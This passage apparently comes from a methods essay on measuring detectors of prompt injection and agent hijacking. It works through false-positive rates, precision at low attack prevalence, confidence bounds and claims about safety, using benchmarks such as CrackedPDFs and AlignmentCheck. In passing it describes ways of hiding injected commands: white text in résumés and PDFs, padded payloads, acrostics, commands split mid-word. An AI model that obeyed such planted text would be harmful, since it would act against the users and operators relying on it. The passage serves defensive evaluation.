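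Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for computer intrusions. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusive record, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. With full recall but a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%, and Axelsson thought nobody would then pay attention to the alarms. He concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

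Tests of newer detectors still tend to use a much higher share of attacks than is expected in practice. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents. In test sets that included both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Their own logistic regression had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of runs were hijacked.

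### Which false-positive rate to use

The 4.0% from CrackedPDFs comes from synthetic one-page files, half of them matched benign documents. If a share *v*ⱼ of the harmless documents in use are of type *j*, and the detector flags a share *f*ⱼ of that type, the overall rate is

*f* = Σ *v*ⱼ*f*ⱼ.

The weighting used for recall also applies to harmless documents, where it can change precision as much as prevalence does. The logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of those designed to look suspicious. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were suspicious-looking.

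The range is even wider for CrackedPDFs. If all 78 false alarms were on the matched files, as the published figures suggest, the detector flagged 8% of those and none of the 973 untouched originals. If only 0.9% of real harmless documents resembled the matched files (the share of hireEZ's harmless résumés with accidental hidden text), the overall false-positive rate would be about 0.07%, and precision at 1% prevalence would be 93% instead of 20%. No false alarms in 973 originals is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3% on such files, which would lower the precision to about 73%.

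All these figures depend on real documents, including much longer ones, behaving like the synthetic ones, so the 20% could be too high or too low.

Two other results illustrate how much the choice of harmless examples matters:

- The best detector trained for *PIDS-Bench* flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless prompts on subjects close to security. With a recall of 98%, its precision at 1% prevalence would be about 44% in the first case and 3% in the second. The paper treats the second rate as the result of a stress test, which can't predict false alarms in use unless one knows how often users raise such subjects.
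- AlignmentCheck, a detector released by Meta, asks a language model whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as that model, Abbasi and colleagues found almost the same recall on two benchmarks, 88% and 87%. But it flagged 3.8% of the harmless runs in one and 31.3% in the other, so its precision at 2% prevalence would be 32% or 5%.

A company can avoid much of this guesswork by running the detector on its own harmless documents, choosing the threshold on one part and measuring the false-positive rate on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless examples, then uses those same examples in the evaluation. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because in use the threshold has to be chosen in advance.

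The false alarm rate should also be measured per unit of work that a false alarm interrupts, such as a task. If a detector flags 1% of harmless tool outputs and an agent reads 20 of them during a task, about 18% of harmless tasks will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

Prevalence is usually uncertain as well. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences and stating the assumed prevalence alongside any single figure. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If only 0.1% are attacks, the defence needs to cut wrongful interventions to 0.1% of harmless interactions to keep about the same precision. The paper also suggests checking only high-risk decisions, such as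 large payments, where attacks should make up a larger share of cases.

### What a test without false alarms can hide

The detector in *ResumeShield* flagged none of the 32 clean résumés, so its measured precision was 100%. If its true false-positive rate were *f*, it would pass all 32 with probability (1 − *f*)³². Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

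*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) = 8.9%.

This is a one-sided 95% bound, and for larger samples it is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of harmless documents. With a recall of 94.4% and a false-positive rate of 8.9%, precision at 1% prevalence would be about 10%. The test result is therefore consistent with anything from every alarm being correct to about nine in ten being false.

The formula also helps determine the sample size a claim requires. At 1% prevalence, this detector would need a false-positive rate below about 0.95% for at least half its alarms to be real. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 310 harmless résumés without a false alarm. At 8 attacks per million documents, the same claim would require about 400,000.

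These bounds account for chance, but not for a change in the kind of document. Abbasi and colleagues trained a word-frequency detector that flagged none of the 825 harmless runs in its own benchmark. That result puts its false-positive rate there at no more than about 0.4%, and its precision at 2% prevalence at no less than 77%. At the same threshold on AgentDojo, it flagged none of the runs, harmless or hijacked.

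### Whether attacks are common or increasing

The share of attacks in a constructed benchmark is the researchers' choice, so it reveals nothing about how common attacks are. Constructed examples can still help to interpret a survey of real documents. If a detector flags a share *g* of all documents, then *g* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and solving for prevalence gives

*p* = (*g* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

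Suppose the CrackedPDFs detector flagged 5% of a company's files. If its false-positive rate is 4%, the estimated prevalence of attacks is 1.0%. If the rate is 3%, the estimate is 2.1%, and if it is 5%, the estimate is zero. When attacks are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Checking flagged documents by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did, is therefore much safer than correcting the count with a rate from synthetic files.

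To claim that attacks are rising, researchers also need to keep the detector and the source of documents the same. If a popular résumé template began to include decorative white text, the number of flagged résumés would rise even with no new attacks. Researchers can check the detector by running it on the same fixed set of constructed attacks during each survey. If its recall changes between surveys, part of the trend may come from the detector.

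The claim must also include the unit being counted, such as pages or hosts. In the part of Common Crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched, injections appeared on about 8 pages per million and about 11 hosts per million. They consider hosts the better unit when a site's operator wrote the injection, because one setting can add it to thousands of pages. For job advertisements and similar material from outside contributors, they also count pages, since many people may have posted on the same host.

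### Whether the system is safe

No set of attacks can establish that a system is safe, because that claim covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. A test can only put an upper bound on the success rate for attacks like those in the set. If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate for such attacks is probably below 1%. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An adaptive attacker would do better by learning from each failure.

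A narrower claim can be based on the system's design, such as software that removes undisplayed text before the model sees it. A benchmark can test whether the software does this for each hiding method in its set. Its results give little evidence about visible payloads, or about hidden text that the software mistakes for displayed text.

### When failure on an unrealistic example counts

A vendor whose detector does badly may object that the failure proves nothing because the examples were unrealistic. The objection is sound if the unrealistic feature caused the failure. Suppose a detector misses a command that the benchmark's program inserted in the middle of a word. Researchers can put the same command on its own line and run the test again. If the detector now finds it, the original failure is only weak evidence that the detector would miss commands that applicants place normally.

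The objection also holds if no attacker could create the example, for instance because it requires write access to a field that only the operator controls. It holds against claims about frequency too, since failure on a rare kind of document does not show that a detector misses many attacks in use.

The objection that real attackers haven't used an example is much weaker if they could easily produce it. Real attackers may never have padded their payloads with 1,200 characters, but anyone who can plant text in a tool's output can make that text longer. Acrostics are a less clear case. Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that their detector could not recognise them without training on them, but nobody has shown that a language model would obey a message spelled out in initial letters. The result identifies a gap in the detector, but the risk to users is unknown.

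A vendor who dismisses a benchmark's missed examples as unrealistic cannot use the detected ones as evidence of performance on real documents, because the same objection applies to them.

### A model statement of results

For CrackedPDFs, a statement that stays within the data could read:

The hybrid detector flagged 971 of 973 synthetic one-page PDFs with hidden instructions (99.8%, 95% interval 99.3% to nearly 100%). It also flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files from the same source (4.0%, interval 3.2% to 5.0%). Half of the 1,946 harmless files were matched to the attacks. The intervals reflect only chance and treat the files as independent. The same program generated the training and test attacks, and the detector did not recognise acrostics when its training data contained none. If both rates held for real documents, about 73% of flagged files would be attacks at a prevalence of 10%, 20%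 at 1%, and 2% at 0.1%. The test did not measure how common attacks are, and it included no real documents, hidden lists of skills or attackers who knew the detector.
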